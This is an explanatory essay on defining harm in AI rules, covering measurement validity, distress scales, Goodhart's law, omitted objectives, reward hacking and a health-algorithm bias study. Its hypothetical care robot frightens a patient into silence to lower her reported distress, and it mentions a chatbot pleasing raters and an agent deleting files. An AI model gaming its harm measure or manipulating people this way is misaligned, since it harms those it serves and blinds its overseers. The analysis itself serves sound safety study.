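# Specifying Harm in Rule-Based AI: Measurable and Unmeasurable Harms

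## Harm rules and what it means to measure a harm

A harm rule is an instruction, constraint or law that forbids or limits harm by an AI system. Engineers build such rules into robots, companies train chatbots on them, and legislators write them into statutes. Each rule has to define harm, and designers usually define it as something that a sensor, a record or a rating can show. This works well for some harms but often works badly for distress (mental suffering such as fear, anguish or humiliation, whether or not it amounts to an illness). A system can then follow its rule and still do what the rule was meant to prevent.

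Suppose a care robot in the home of an 82-year-old woman has one harm rule: prevent falls and injuries. The robot warns her about the wet step, the ice and the traffic, and when she reaches for her coat, it tells her again how badly a broken hip can end. After a few months, she no longer leaves the house. She has not fallen, so the robot has followed the rule its maker wrote, but that rule does not cover the harm of keeping her indoors.

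Human carers face the same difficulty. Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, point out that a straitjacket and a padded room would keep almost anyone physically safe but would take away their liberty and their protection from psychological cruelty. The woman's fear is also plausible. Lee and Tak (2023), in *A concept analysis of fear of falling in older adults*, drew on 16 studies, most of them based on interviews, in which older people described shrinking lives, with fewer walks, fewer visits and more hours on the sofa. Moderate fear helped to prevent falls, but excessive fear raised the risk. Over time, the robot might therefore fail even at the one task its maker gave it.

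### The forms a harm rule takes

Much of the technical work on harm rules comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns a policy (a way of choosing what to do in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible. The simplest harm rule in this setting is a penalty in the objective, so that the system maximises reward minus λ times harm, where λ is a weight. The system will still accept a harm if the reward is large enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a robot that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere. Suppose an outing earns the care robot 1 point and carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a fall. If the penalty for a fall is 100 points, the expected penalty is 0.1 points, and the robot goes along with the outing. If the penalty is 2,000 points, the expected penalty is 2 points,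 and the robot does what it can to keep her in.

A hard constraint takes harm out of the score and puts a limit on it instead. In the usual notation the system must

$$\text{maximise } V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \xi,$$

where π is the policy, V_r the total reward it can expect, V_c the total harm or "cost" it can expect, and ξ the limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven versions of this idea, and some are a good deal harder than others. A limit on expected cost works as a budget. If the care robot may allow 0.2 expected falls a year, 200 outings fit within it. Stricter versions demand that cost stay under the limit at every single step, with probability 1. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit at zero, on the ground that in safety-critical work the system should never enter an unsafe state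 at all. For the care robot that would mean no outings.

Penalties and constraints are closely related, because many algorithms handle a constraint by turning it back into a penalty and adjusting λ until the limit holds. This is why *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes λ as the "price" of a violation. Both forms also depend on a cost function that someone has to write. If the cost is 1 when the woman falls and 0 otherwise, a month she spends terrified indoors without falling has a cost of 0 for any choice of λ or ξ.

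A written principle states the rule in ordinary language and leaves much of its application to the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the document that describes how the company intends its models to behave. That document separates hard rules from defaults that users can override. The hard rules mostly concern catastrophic risk, direct physical harm, law-breaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority among instructions. The policy against abusive language is a default, which a user can override by asking for a roast. *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, relies more on judgement and keeps strict rules mainly for cases where errors would be severe. In one of its examples, which concerns distress, a model that learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, might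 also learn to care more about covering itself than about the person.

Principles written in words have the advantage that they can mention fear without putting a number on it. But training a model on a principle, or checking whether the model follows it, still requires measurement. OpenAI published test scenarios alongside its explanation, and each test needs a procedure for deciding whether a reply was acceptable.

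### Measures, proxies and validity

A measure is a procedure that turns something in the world into a number or category, such as a force reading, a count of falls or a questionnaire score. Height is easy to measure, but fear is harder because no instrument can measure it directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such things unobservable constructs and stress that anyone who measures one has to assume some link between the construct and what can be observed.

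A proxy is a measure used in place of the thing that matters because it is easier to obtain. A well-known example comes from American healthcare, where models selected patients for programmes of extra care. Many of these models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need. But cost also depends on access to care, and much less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black.

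Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users want it to capture. Reliability is a separate property, which a measure has if it gives the same answer when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a change that is hard to reconcile with any idea of good teaching. The care robot's fall counter would easily count as reliable. But if the family wanted her to be well, it has poor content validity, the psychologists' term for coverage of everything relevant. It may also have poor predictive validity, since a month without falls is poor evidence about next year's health when the person has stopped walking. *Measurement and Fairness* divides validity into seven aspects, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same scheme to language models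 that grade other models' output, a common way of checking written principles.

Optimisation is the search for the action or setting that scores highest on a stated objective. It makes weak validity more dangerous because a program that optimises a fall chart has only the chart to work with, while a nurse who reads the chart can also see that the patient is frightened. Measures tend to stop tracking what they stood for once they become targets, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

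### What "unmeasurable" can mean

People who call a harm unmeasurable may mean that nobody has measured it. The care robot keeps no record of fear, but a visiting nurse could produce one in a few minutes with a questionnaire. Such data is missing because of cost or habit, or because nobody asked for it, and the solution is to collect it.

They may also mean that every available measurement contains error. In the simplest model, each reading equals the true value plus an error, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true value. Averaging does not remove errors that lean one way. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height but men do so more often and by more, and averaging a million profiles would leave that bias in place. Reports of distress are prone to the same kind of error. Several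 of the people in Lee and Tak's material feared having to move into an institution, and a woman with that fear has a good reason to tell the robot that she is fine even if she is distressed.

Measuring a harm is hardest when people disagree about what a correct measure would be. Researchers still disagree about fear of falling, even though it is a small, well-studied fear. The Falls Efficacy Scale treats it as low confidence in one's ability to avoid falls during everyday activities. The Fear of Falling Questionnaire has questions about expected harm, the size of the threat and the ability to cope. An international working group prefers the term "concern", which older people find more acceptable because it sounds less intense. More data will not settle which of these is right. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that seemingly technical disputes over definitions of fairness are really disputes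 about values, and that people should treat them as such. A harm rule should therefore state which understanding of the harm it uses.

A single harm can have all of these problems. It still helps to know which one is blocking progress, because a new sensor solves only some of them.

### Measuring distress

Researchers measure distress by asking people, by watching what they do, and by recording what happens in their bodies.

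The most direct way to measure psychological distress is to ask about it. The Kessler 6 scale (K6), a widely used six-question survey, asks how often in the past 30 days a person has felt nervous, hopeless, restless or fidgety, too depressed to be cheered up, worthless, or that everything was an effort. Each answer scores from 0 (none of the time) to 4 (all of the time), for a total of 0 to 24. *Distinct impacts of high intensity caregiving on caregivers’ mental health* uses the standard bands, in which 13 or more means serious distress and 5 to 12 means moderate distress.

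The K6 has better evidence behind it than most measures a designer could use. According to *Brief Mental Health Disorder Screening Questionnaires and Use with Public Safety Personnel*, its accuracy in surveys across 14 countries ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale (the "area under the curve") where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of people with and without serious mental illness. The difficulty is in choosing a cut-off. For a cut-off of 13 or more, *Problem gambling, associations with comorbid health conditions, substance use, and behavioural addictions* gives a sensitivity of 0.36, a specificity of 0.96 and an overall accuracy of 0.92. In a group of 1,000 people, 60 of whom have a serious mental illness, the test would find about 22 of the 60, miss 38, and wrongly flag about 38 people who are well. It would be about 92% correct, but classifying everyone as healthy would be 94%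 correct. Lowering the cut-off to 5 would find about 46 of the 60 but wrongly flag about 235 people who are well.

If the woman with the robot filled in the K6, she might answer that she feels nervous most of the time, and restless and weighed down some of the time, for a total of 7. A rule that counted only scores of 13 and above would record no harm. The K6 was designed for a different purpose, which was to estimate how common serious mental illness is in whole populations. Like every questionnaire, it also depends on people being able and willing to answer. *Fear of falling and associated activity restriction in older people*, a Belgian survey of people aged 65 and over, left out of its analysis the questionnaires that respondents had filled in with someone else's help, and those respondents may well have been among the frailest.

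A robot could easily measure behaviour without asking its owner anything, for example by counting how often they go out. But in the same Belgian survey, 59.1% of respondents reported a fear of falling and only 33.2% reported restricting their activities, so at least a quarter of respondents were afraid but had not cut back. Counting outings would miss all of these people, and it would mistake those who stay in because they like being at home for people who are afraid.

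Facial expressions have attracted more interest and argument than any other behaviour. The classical view, which goes back to Darwin and to Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen's work from the 1960s, holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a universal expression. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* cites a study across 27 countries that found significant agreement about which face goes with which emotion. More recent work supports this view less. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal recognition. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 categories of emotion. The actors' faces varied widely for the same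 emotion, and only fear, happiness and surprise showed even moderate consistency. Viewers also read the same face differently once they knew the scenario.

Fear is on that short list, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone building a care robot. But the actors were portraying emotions, and viewers who agree on what a face conveys may still be wrong about what the person feels. A camera's "calm" label is therefore weak evidence that the person is calm. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the question as still under debate and argue that the body and the situation matter as well as the face.

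Physiological measures include heart rate, sweat on the skin and stress hormones such as cortisol. They are harder to fake than answers to questions and can run all day, but they mainly track arousal. A pulse of 110 may result from terror, climbing stairs or excitement at seeing family.

### Whether suffering fits on one scale

When a rule covers more than one person, somebody has to decide whether to measure their distress on a single scale. Suppose a care home can choose between two alarm systems. Under the first, one resident's distress is 4 and another's is 1, while under the second, both are at 2. The totals are 5 and 4, so the second system looks better. But if each person's numbers show only which outcomes are worse for that person, and by what proportion, the size of each person's unit is arbitrary. Multiplying the second resident's figures by three changes the totals to 7 and 8,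 so the first system now looks better, even though neither resident's distress has changed. Sceptics use this argument against comparing distress between people, and in response much of the economics of collective choice worked from each individual's own ranking of outcomes, as Kenneth Arrow did.

Defenders of comparison reply that people make such judgements constantly and often agree. Arrow himself discussed judgements of the form "it is worse to be this person in this situation than that person in that one". Nearly everyone would rather be the resident mildly annoyed by an alarm than the one terrified by it. A triage nurse has to compare one patient's pain with another's to do the job. Ethical views that give special priority to reducing suffering generally also require some comparison of this sort to determine where suffering is worst.

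The defenders seem right about large differences and the sceptics about small ones. We can be fairly confident that a K6 score of 20 reflects more distress than another person's 2, but the difference between 11 and 9 may reflect only how two people use the words "some of the time". Comparing each resident with her own earlier answers avoids most of this problem, but a rule that weighs one resident's distress against another's cannot avoid it.

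### Diffuse harm

Diffuse harm is harm with no single identifiable moment, cause or victim, and there are two quite different ways for that to come about.

Harm can build up slowly. *Prospective Study on the Impact of Fear of Falling on Functional Decline* explains that when fear leads to excessive avoidance, muscles and balance weaken, which leads to more restriction and further weakening. Each skipped walk does almost no damage, so no log would have an entry for the day the harm happened. A constraint that limits harm at each step would never be triggered. One that adds up harm over time could work if the cost function records the small amounts. Even then, they may count for very little, because these formulas often discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a harm one year away counts for less than 3% of the same harm today.

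Harm can also be spread thinly over many people. If the robot is in 10,000 homes and raises its owners' K6 scores by half a point on average, the effect can't be seen in any one owner's score, because scores are whole numbers and drift from month to month. But it would be clear from comparing the owners with 10,000 similar people who have no robot. If scores vary by about 4 points from person to person, chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 0.06 points between the two groups' averages. The harm is therefore measurable only in the group, and nobody could say which owners had suffered it. A harm rule that set a limit of, say, three points for each owner might not be clearly breached in any of the homes.

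## Why a system can obey a measured limit and defeat its purpose

Suppose the care robot also has to get its owner to take her medicine and has only four ways to do it. It can ask gently, sound an alarm every minute until she swallows the pill, warn her that patients who complain end up in a nursing home, or hold her arm until she gives in. The table gives invented numbers for each plan.

| Plan | Task score | Force | True distress | Reported distress | Real value |
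|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask gently | 6 | 0 N | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound an alarm every minute | 9 | 0 N | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Warn that complaints lead to a nursing home | 8.5 | 0 N | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hold her arm | 9.9 | 150 N | 9 | 9 | 0.9 |

The task score, from 0 to 10, reflects how reliably she takes her pills. Force is what the robot's arm exerts on hers, and 150 newtons is about the weight of a 15-kilogram suitcase. True distress, also out of 10, is how bad the experience is for her, which the robot cannot observe. Reported distress is the number she gives when the robot asks. Real value, the task score minus true distress, represents what she and her family would want the robot to maximise.

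With no harm rule, the robot picks the plan with the highest task score, which is holding her arm, for a real value of 0.9. A limit of 100 N rules that plan out, so the robot switches to the plan with the next-highest task score, the alarm, and the real value rises to 3. The robot no longer grips her arm, but the alarm causes her 6 points of distress. Tightening the limit to 10 N, or to zero, would change nothing, because none of the remaining plans uses any force.

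A designer who notices the problem might drop the force limit and subtract reported distress from the task score. The four plans then score 5, 3, 8.5 and 0.9, and the robot chooses the warning. The warning's real value is 0.5, which is worse than the result with no rule. The woman who receives it is terrified and has learned that it is dangerous to say so. Restoring the force limit would not change the robot's choice, because the warning involves no force.

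Changing the weight on reported distress doesn't help either. If the robot maximises the task score minus λ times reported distress, it holds her arm when λ is below about 0.16 and gives the warning above that. No value of λ leads it to ask gently. With the force limit also in place, it sounds the alarm when λ is below about 0.08 and gives the warning above that, so a designer who raised λ out of greater concern for her distress would make her worse off.

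The same measure works well if the robot cannot give the warning, perhaps because its maker has removed every sentence about nursing homes from its speech. The remaining plans score 5, 3 and 0.9, and the robot asks gently.

Some of this depends on how much weight distress gets relative to task score. Anyone who counts a point of distress as more than 1.4 points of task score would rank holding her arm below the warning. But asking gently is the best plan for anyone who counts it as more than 0.6 points, and the robot chooses that plan only when the warning is unavailable.

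A measure of harm therefore helps only if the system cannot change the reading without changing the harm. A force sensor meets this condition for force because the robot, unless it tampers with the sensor, can lower the reading only by pressing less hard. Reported distress meets it for three of the plans but not for one, and that one is enough to make the measure unreliable when the robot compares them all.

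The test is slightly too strict, because a measure can work despite some error if it is accurate enough that concealing harm gives the robot no advantage. Suppose a visiting nurse rates the woman's distress and detects some of what she doesn't report. The robot will choose the gentle plan once the nurse scores the warning above 3.5 points, less than half its true score of 8.

Ordinary validation could miss the problem. Reported and true distress agree perfectly across the three plans without the warning. Even with the warning included, their correlation is about 0.49, which many researchers would accept for a questionnaire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that a positive correlation in one set of data does not show that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. The designer would need to validate the questionnaire on the plans the robot might actually choose,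 including those no decent human carer would try.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Strathern later extended the point to any measure that people turn into a target. The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea first. He warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

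This general version of the law covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. The option with the best reading probably owes part of that reading to luck. Suppose the robot tries 100 tones of voice and keeps the one with the lowest reported distress. If the real differences between tones are as large as the errors in her answers, and both follow a bell curve, a tone that scores 3 points better than average will typically be only 1.5 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly mild here, since the robot still ends up with a better tone than most.

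The effect stops being mild when very large errors are common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines what happens as selection on a proxy gets harder. Harder selection remains useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common by comparison, harder selection first stops helping and then does harm. The warning about the nursing home is an extreme error, 8 points on a 10-point scale. A robot that searches thousands of plans is more likely to find an error like this than one that compares four.

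Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down outside them. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument reads too low when the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the recorded speed no longer matches the wind damage. Complaints might behave in the same way. A mildly upset patient complains more as she gets more upset, but a terrified one may stop talking. A designer who had watched only ordinary days would have no data on this reversal, and a robot that minimises complaints could frighten a patient until she stops complaining.

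Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on a step leading to it, without acting on the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises them without improving students' learning. The robot's warning works in much the same way. Distress normally makes a person willing to complain, but the warning makes her less willing, so the complaints stop and her distress increases.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the authority ties a reward to a measure, and the agent then changes something the authority had assumed was fixed. The designer of the care robot assumed the patient's honesty was fixed, so the warning fits this description too. Manheim and Garrabrant note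 that the variants often occur together. The patient could also become the adversary. If she learned that a high rating stops the reminders, she would have a reason to report a 6 when the robot had asked her gently, and the gentle plan would then score 0.

The remedy depends on the mechanism. Taking more readings reduces only random error. Data from unusual conditions would help with the patient who goes silent. For measures people try to game, Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, suggests combining several imperfect measures, keeping the choice of measure secret, choosing among measures at random, or choosing one only afterwards. He worries that secrecy is unfair to people such as academics applying for tenure, who deserve to know how they will be judged. This objection hardly applies to a robot. If the nurse's ratings never enter the robot's training or its choice of actions,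 the robot cannot optimise against them, and they may stay informative after its own questionnaire has become useless.

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to every target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the real goal. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. With the 100 N limit, for example, the robot still sought the highest task score the limit allowed, and the patient was better off than before.

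### Objectives that leave something out

A rule can also fail because it leaves out something that matters, even when every measure in it is accurate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how bad the result can be in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives the robot an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot changes the world step by step to improve only those.

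In the care robot example, real value is the sum of four attributes: medicine taken, physical safety, calm, and control over her own day. The squares of these attributes may add up to at most 100, a resource limit that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use in an example of their own. Suppose the robot's objective covers only medicine and safety.

| Stage | Medicine | Safety | Calm | Control | Robot's score | Real value |
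|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A designer who tested the robot up to the midpoint would see both the score and the real value rise. Past the midpoint, the score keeps rising but the real value falls. The robot has no reason to stop while any calm or control is left, because it can always give up a little of either for more medicine or safety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the process settles at all, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

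In this version the loss stops at zero, because with squares in the resource limit, the robot gains nothing by pushing calm below zero. The main theorem concerns worlds where each reduction keeps freeing resources. There, real value eventually falls below any level anyone cares to name, whichever attributes the objective mentions, as long as it leaves at least one out. The guarantee holds exactly when, for every level of value u, the set

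$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which for sets like this means closed and bounded. Here s is a state of the world, C(s) ≤ 0 means that the state is possible with the available resources, and U is real value. In plain terms, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Strong enough diminishing returns guarantee this, along with some technical conditions. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to do serious damage.

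These assumptions matter in practice. If calm could never fall below mild irritation, the loss would be limited. If the robot stopped at "good enough", it might never reach the bad region. A robot with only four plans can do no worse than the worst of them. The model also rules out medicine and calm rising together indefinitely. A patient who understands her treatment may take her pills more reliably and worry less, but the model allows both gains only while there are resources to spare. A forced trade-off seems a reasonable assumption for the robot's time but much less so for its tone of voice, because a kind tone uses about as many resources as a harsh one.

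The theorem still applies when the robot has a hard limit. A force limit rules out some states, and the robot then optimises its incomplete objective over the rest. The limit therefore protects calm only where disturbing it would take more force than the limit allows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that holds constant every attribute its score omits. Each gain in that robot's score would be a real gain, but the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of things, which they regard as fundamentally difficult.

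A person could also revise the objective at regular intervals. If the robot might waste resources, destroying a great deal of calm for a tiny gain in medicine, the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off at once. If it never wastes resources, the person can do better by putting into the objective the attributes that currently give the most real value for the resources they use. The robot is then guaranteed to improve her life within some distance of the starting point. In the table, those attributes are medicine and safety at the start, so the designer's choice was right at first. By the midpoint, all four attributes give the same return and the guarantee no longer holds.

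The family would have to notice this and step in, and the robot would have to change things slowly enough to give them time. They would also need some idea of how calm she is, so regular revision moves the problem of measuring calm from the robot to the family, who at least have no reason to keep her quiet.

### Rewarding the work that shows

Economists had studied a version of this problem in human workers much earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

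In the Holmstrom–Milgrom model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer can reward only the results it can measure. Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly and the teaching of higher-level thinking not at all. If the teacher does some of both, the best reward per unit of measured work is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-level thinking. C₁₂ is how much harder an extra hour on basic skills makes it for the teacher to put further effort into higher-level thinking, and C₂₂ is how much harder an extra hour on higher-level thinking makes it. In this example, B₁ and B₂ both equal 1. If the two tasks compete for the teacher's energy and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.8, the best reward for basic skills is 0.2, because a larger one would pull too much effort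 away from higher-level thinking. If the tasks have no effect on each other, the best reward is 1. If teaching one makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.5, the best reward is 1.5, which is more than the measured work is worth in itself.

When the unmeasured part of a job is essential, the best reward for the measured part can be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although the date is easy to check. A builder racing for a bonus may neglect the care and courtesy that the homeowner cannot specify. They find a similar pattern in American fast food, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales but managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees benefit from the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason to protect it, while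 a manager on commission could run it down. This evidence fits their model but does not prove it.

Zero reward works for people because, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, most workers are willing to do a certain amount of work without extra pay and to divide it as the employer asks. A program that learns only from its objective has no such willingness, so removing the reward for medicine-taking would leave the care robot with no reason to do the job.

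Two of their other remedies carry over better to AI. An employer can restrict competing activities when it cannot measure performance well, as the care robot's maker did by removing all talk of nursing homes. An employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The robot could dispense the pills and record whether she takes them, while a nurse does any persuading. Makers of real medicine-reminder robots face the same choice.

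Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. They allow that training may give a system some concern for qualities that nobody measures. A share λ of the system's behaviour comes from its evaluation (this λ is not the weight on a penalty), and the remaining 1 − λ comes from the designer's real goals. If a quality has true importance w and weight r in the evaluation, the system gives it a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w when it is measured and only (1 − λ)w when it is not. Wang and Huang prove that the system puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the designer would want, or at most the same amount.

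Wang and Huang's result gives the direction of the distortion, but the size of the loss can vary a great deal. Suppose medicine and calm matter equally, the evaluation covers only medicine and weights it correctly, the robot has 10 units of effort, and each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it. The ideal split is 5 and 5, for a total value of 4.47. With λ at 0.5, the robot splits its effort 8 to 2, and the total falls to 4.24, a loss of about 5%. With λ at 0.9, it puts only 0.1 units into calm, and the loss is about 23%. They describe the distortion as structural, "not a correctable bug", but designers could still reduce it by measuring more qualities or lowering λ. One of their examples is a chatbot that learns to please its raters at the expense of accuracy.

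In their main proof, each quality also gets its own separate effort from a shared budget. That leaves out actions that serve two qualities at once, such as five minutes of friendly conversation that calms the patient and also gets the pill taken. When the same action reduces both measured and unmeasured harm, rewarding a reduction in the measured harm helps with both. The force limit had a modest effect of this kind. Gripping the patient's arm can both bruise and frighten her, so a rule that mentioned only force also cut her distress from 9 to 6. A designer needs to find out whether the easiest way to improve the reading also improves what the reading leaves out.

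### Health costs as a proxy for illness

In the healthcare case from the previous section, the proxy passed the obvious test. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained a commercial model's inputs, outputs and objective, together with records of what later happened to the patients. Outside researchers rarely get such access. The model belonged to a family of tools that, by industry estimates, health systems apply to about 200 million people in the United States each year. It used the previous year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs for the coming year, and it did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Doctors considered those above the 55th percentile for a place.

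The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995, so anyone who checked only costs would have found little evidence of bias.

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These differences arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the spending gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to differences in trust and in how doctors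 treat patients. A more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the bias more closely.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of this gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. By the researchers' test, that difference could easily be due to chance.

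They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted, and tested them on patients whose records were not used in training. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
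| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. But the selected group accounted for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%, a drawback for a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. The 26.7% is not directly comparable with the 46.5% in the simulation, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, while the model had to predict them. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the records only after a diagnosis, so the count probably still understates illness among people who see doctors less often.

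The gap between cost and need existed before anyone built the model in this study, and using the model to select the top few per cent turned that gap into decisions about care. The model could not silence anyone or change the readings, so it was not gaming its measure. The study is therefore good evidence that a convenient proxy can pass a test of accuracy and still defeat its purpose. It does not support the idea that losses grow without limit, and the remedy was fairly simple once someone had measured health separately.

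The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, the Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced predicted cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result came from the company's data before any rollout, and Obermeyer and colleagues described a rollout only as a goal.

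State regulators in New York wrote to the model's maker, Optum, to demand that it stop using the model or produce evidence against the study, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm* quoted a statement in which Optum welcomed the researchers' confirmation that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". In 2020, Milliman, another company that makes risk scores, used the study's definition of bias to test its own models. Members of Congress later requested a wider review of how the use of race in clinical algorithms affects patients. The review covered studies from January 2011 to September 2023 and also assessed ways to reduce bias in building and deploying such tools, AJMC reported.

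## Defining harm as a change for the worse from a baseline

Harm can be defined as a change for the worse from a baseline. Under this definition, an action is harmful if it leaves something worse than it was before, or worse than it would otherwise have been. A force limit, by contrast, defines harm by a reading at one moment. To define harm by comparison, a designer has to choose a baseline and decide what counts as worse.

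### A list of protected facts

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives an early version of this definition. Its title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of the paper's examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of documents such as scientific papers) without copying them to tape.

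Their remedy works inside the agent's planner, the component that puts together a sequence of actions before the agent carries any of them out. The designer gives the planner a constraint called dont-disturb, which names a sentence C that the agent must not make false. For the disk, C could be "f is on the backup tape or f still exists as a file", where f stands for any file. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every way θ of filling in the variables,

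$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \ \text{ then } \ W_j \models C\theta \quad \text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

W₀ is the world at the start, W_j is the world after the j-th action, and ⊨ means that the sentence is true in that world. Any instance of C that is true at the start must therefore still be true after every action.

The baseline here is the starting state, and the agent has no duty to improve on it. If a constraint protects the privacy of someone's files and one of them is already open to everyone, the agent can leave that file open. Dont-disturb constraints therefore can never conflict with each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

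Before adding an action to the plan, the planner checks the action's effects against each constraint. Suppose it is considering a command to delete paper.tex, which is not on tape. Weld and Etzioni give it four possible responses:

- **Disavow.** If the damage already existed at the start, the planner can ignore the threat. But paper.tex does exist, so deleting it would be new damage.
- **Confront.** If the damage happens only under some condition, the planner can make sure the condition is false. If the command spared locked files, for example, the planner could lock paper.tex first. The ordinary delete command has no such condition.
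- **Evade.** The planner can add a step that keeps the protected sentence true, in this case by copying paper.tex to tape before deleting it.
- **Refuse.** The planner can drop the command and look for another way to free space.

If every way of freeing enough space would destroy valuable files, the agent should refuse the user's request, because dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal.

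A weaker constraint, restore, lets the agent make a mess as long as it cleans up. It applies only to W_n, the world at the end of the plan. Any instance of C that held at the start must hold again by then, unless the user's goal G requires it to be false:

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \ \text{ then } \ (W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta).$$

An agent searching old mail might decompress some files and compress them again afterwards. The user's goal takes priority over restore, so the planner first works out how to achieve the goal and then tries to add each part of the cleanup, skipping any it cannot achieve.

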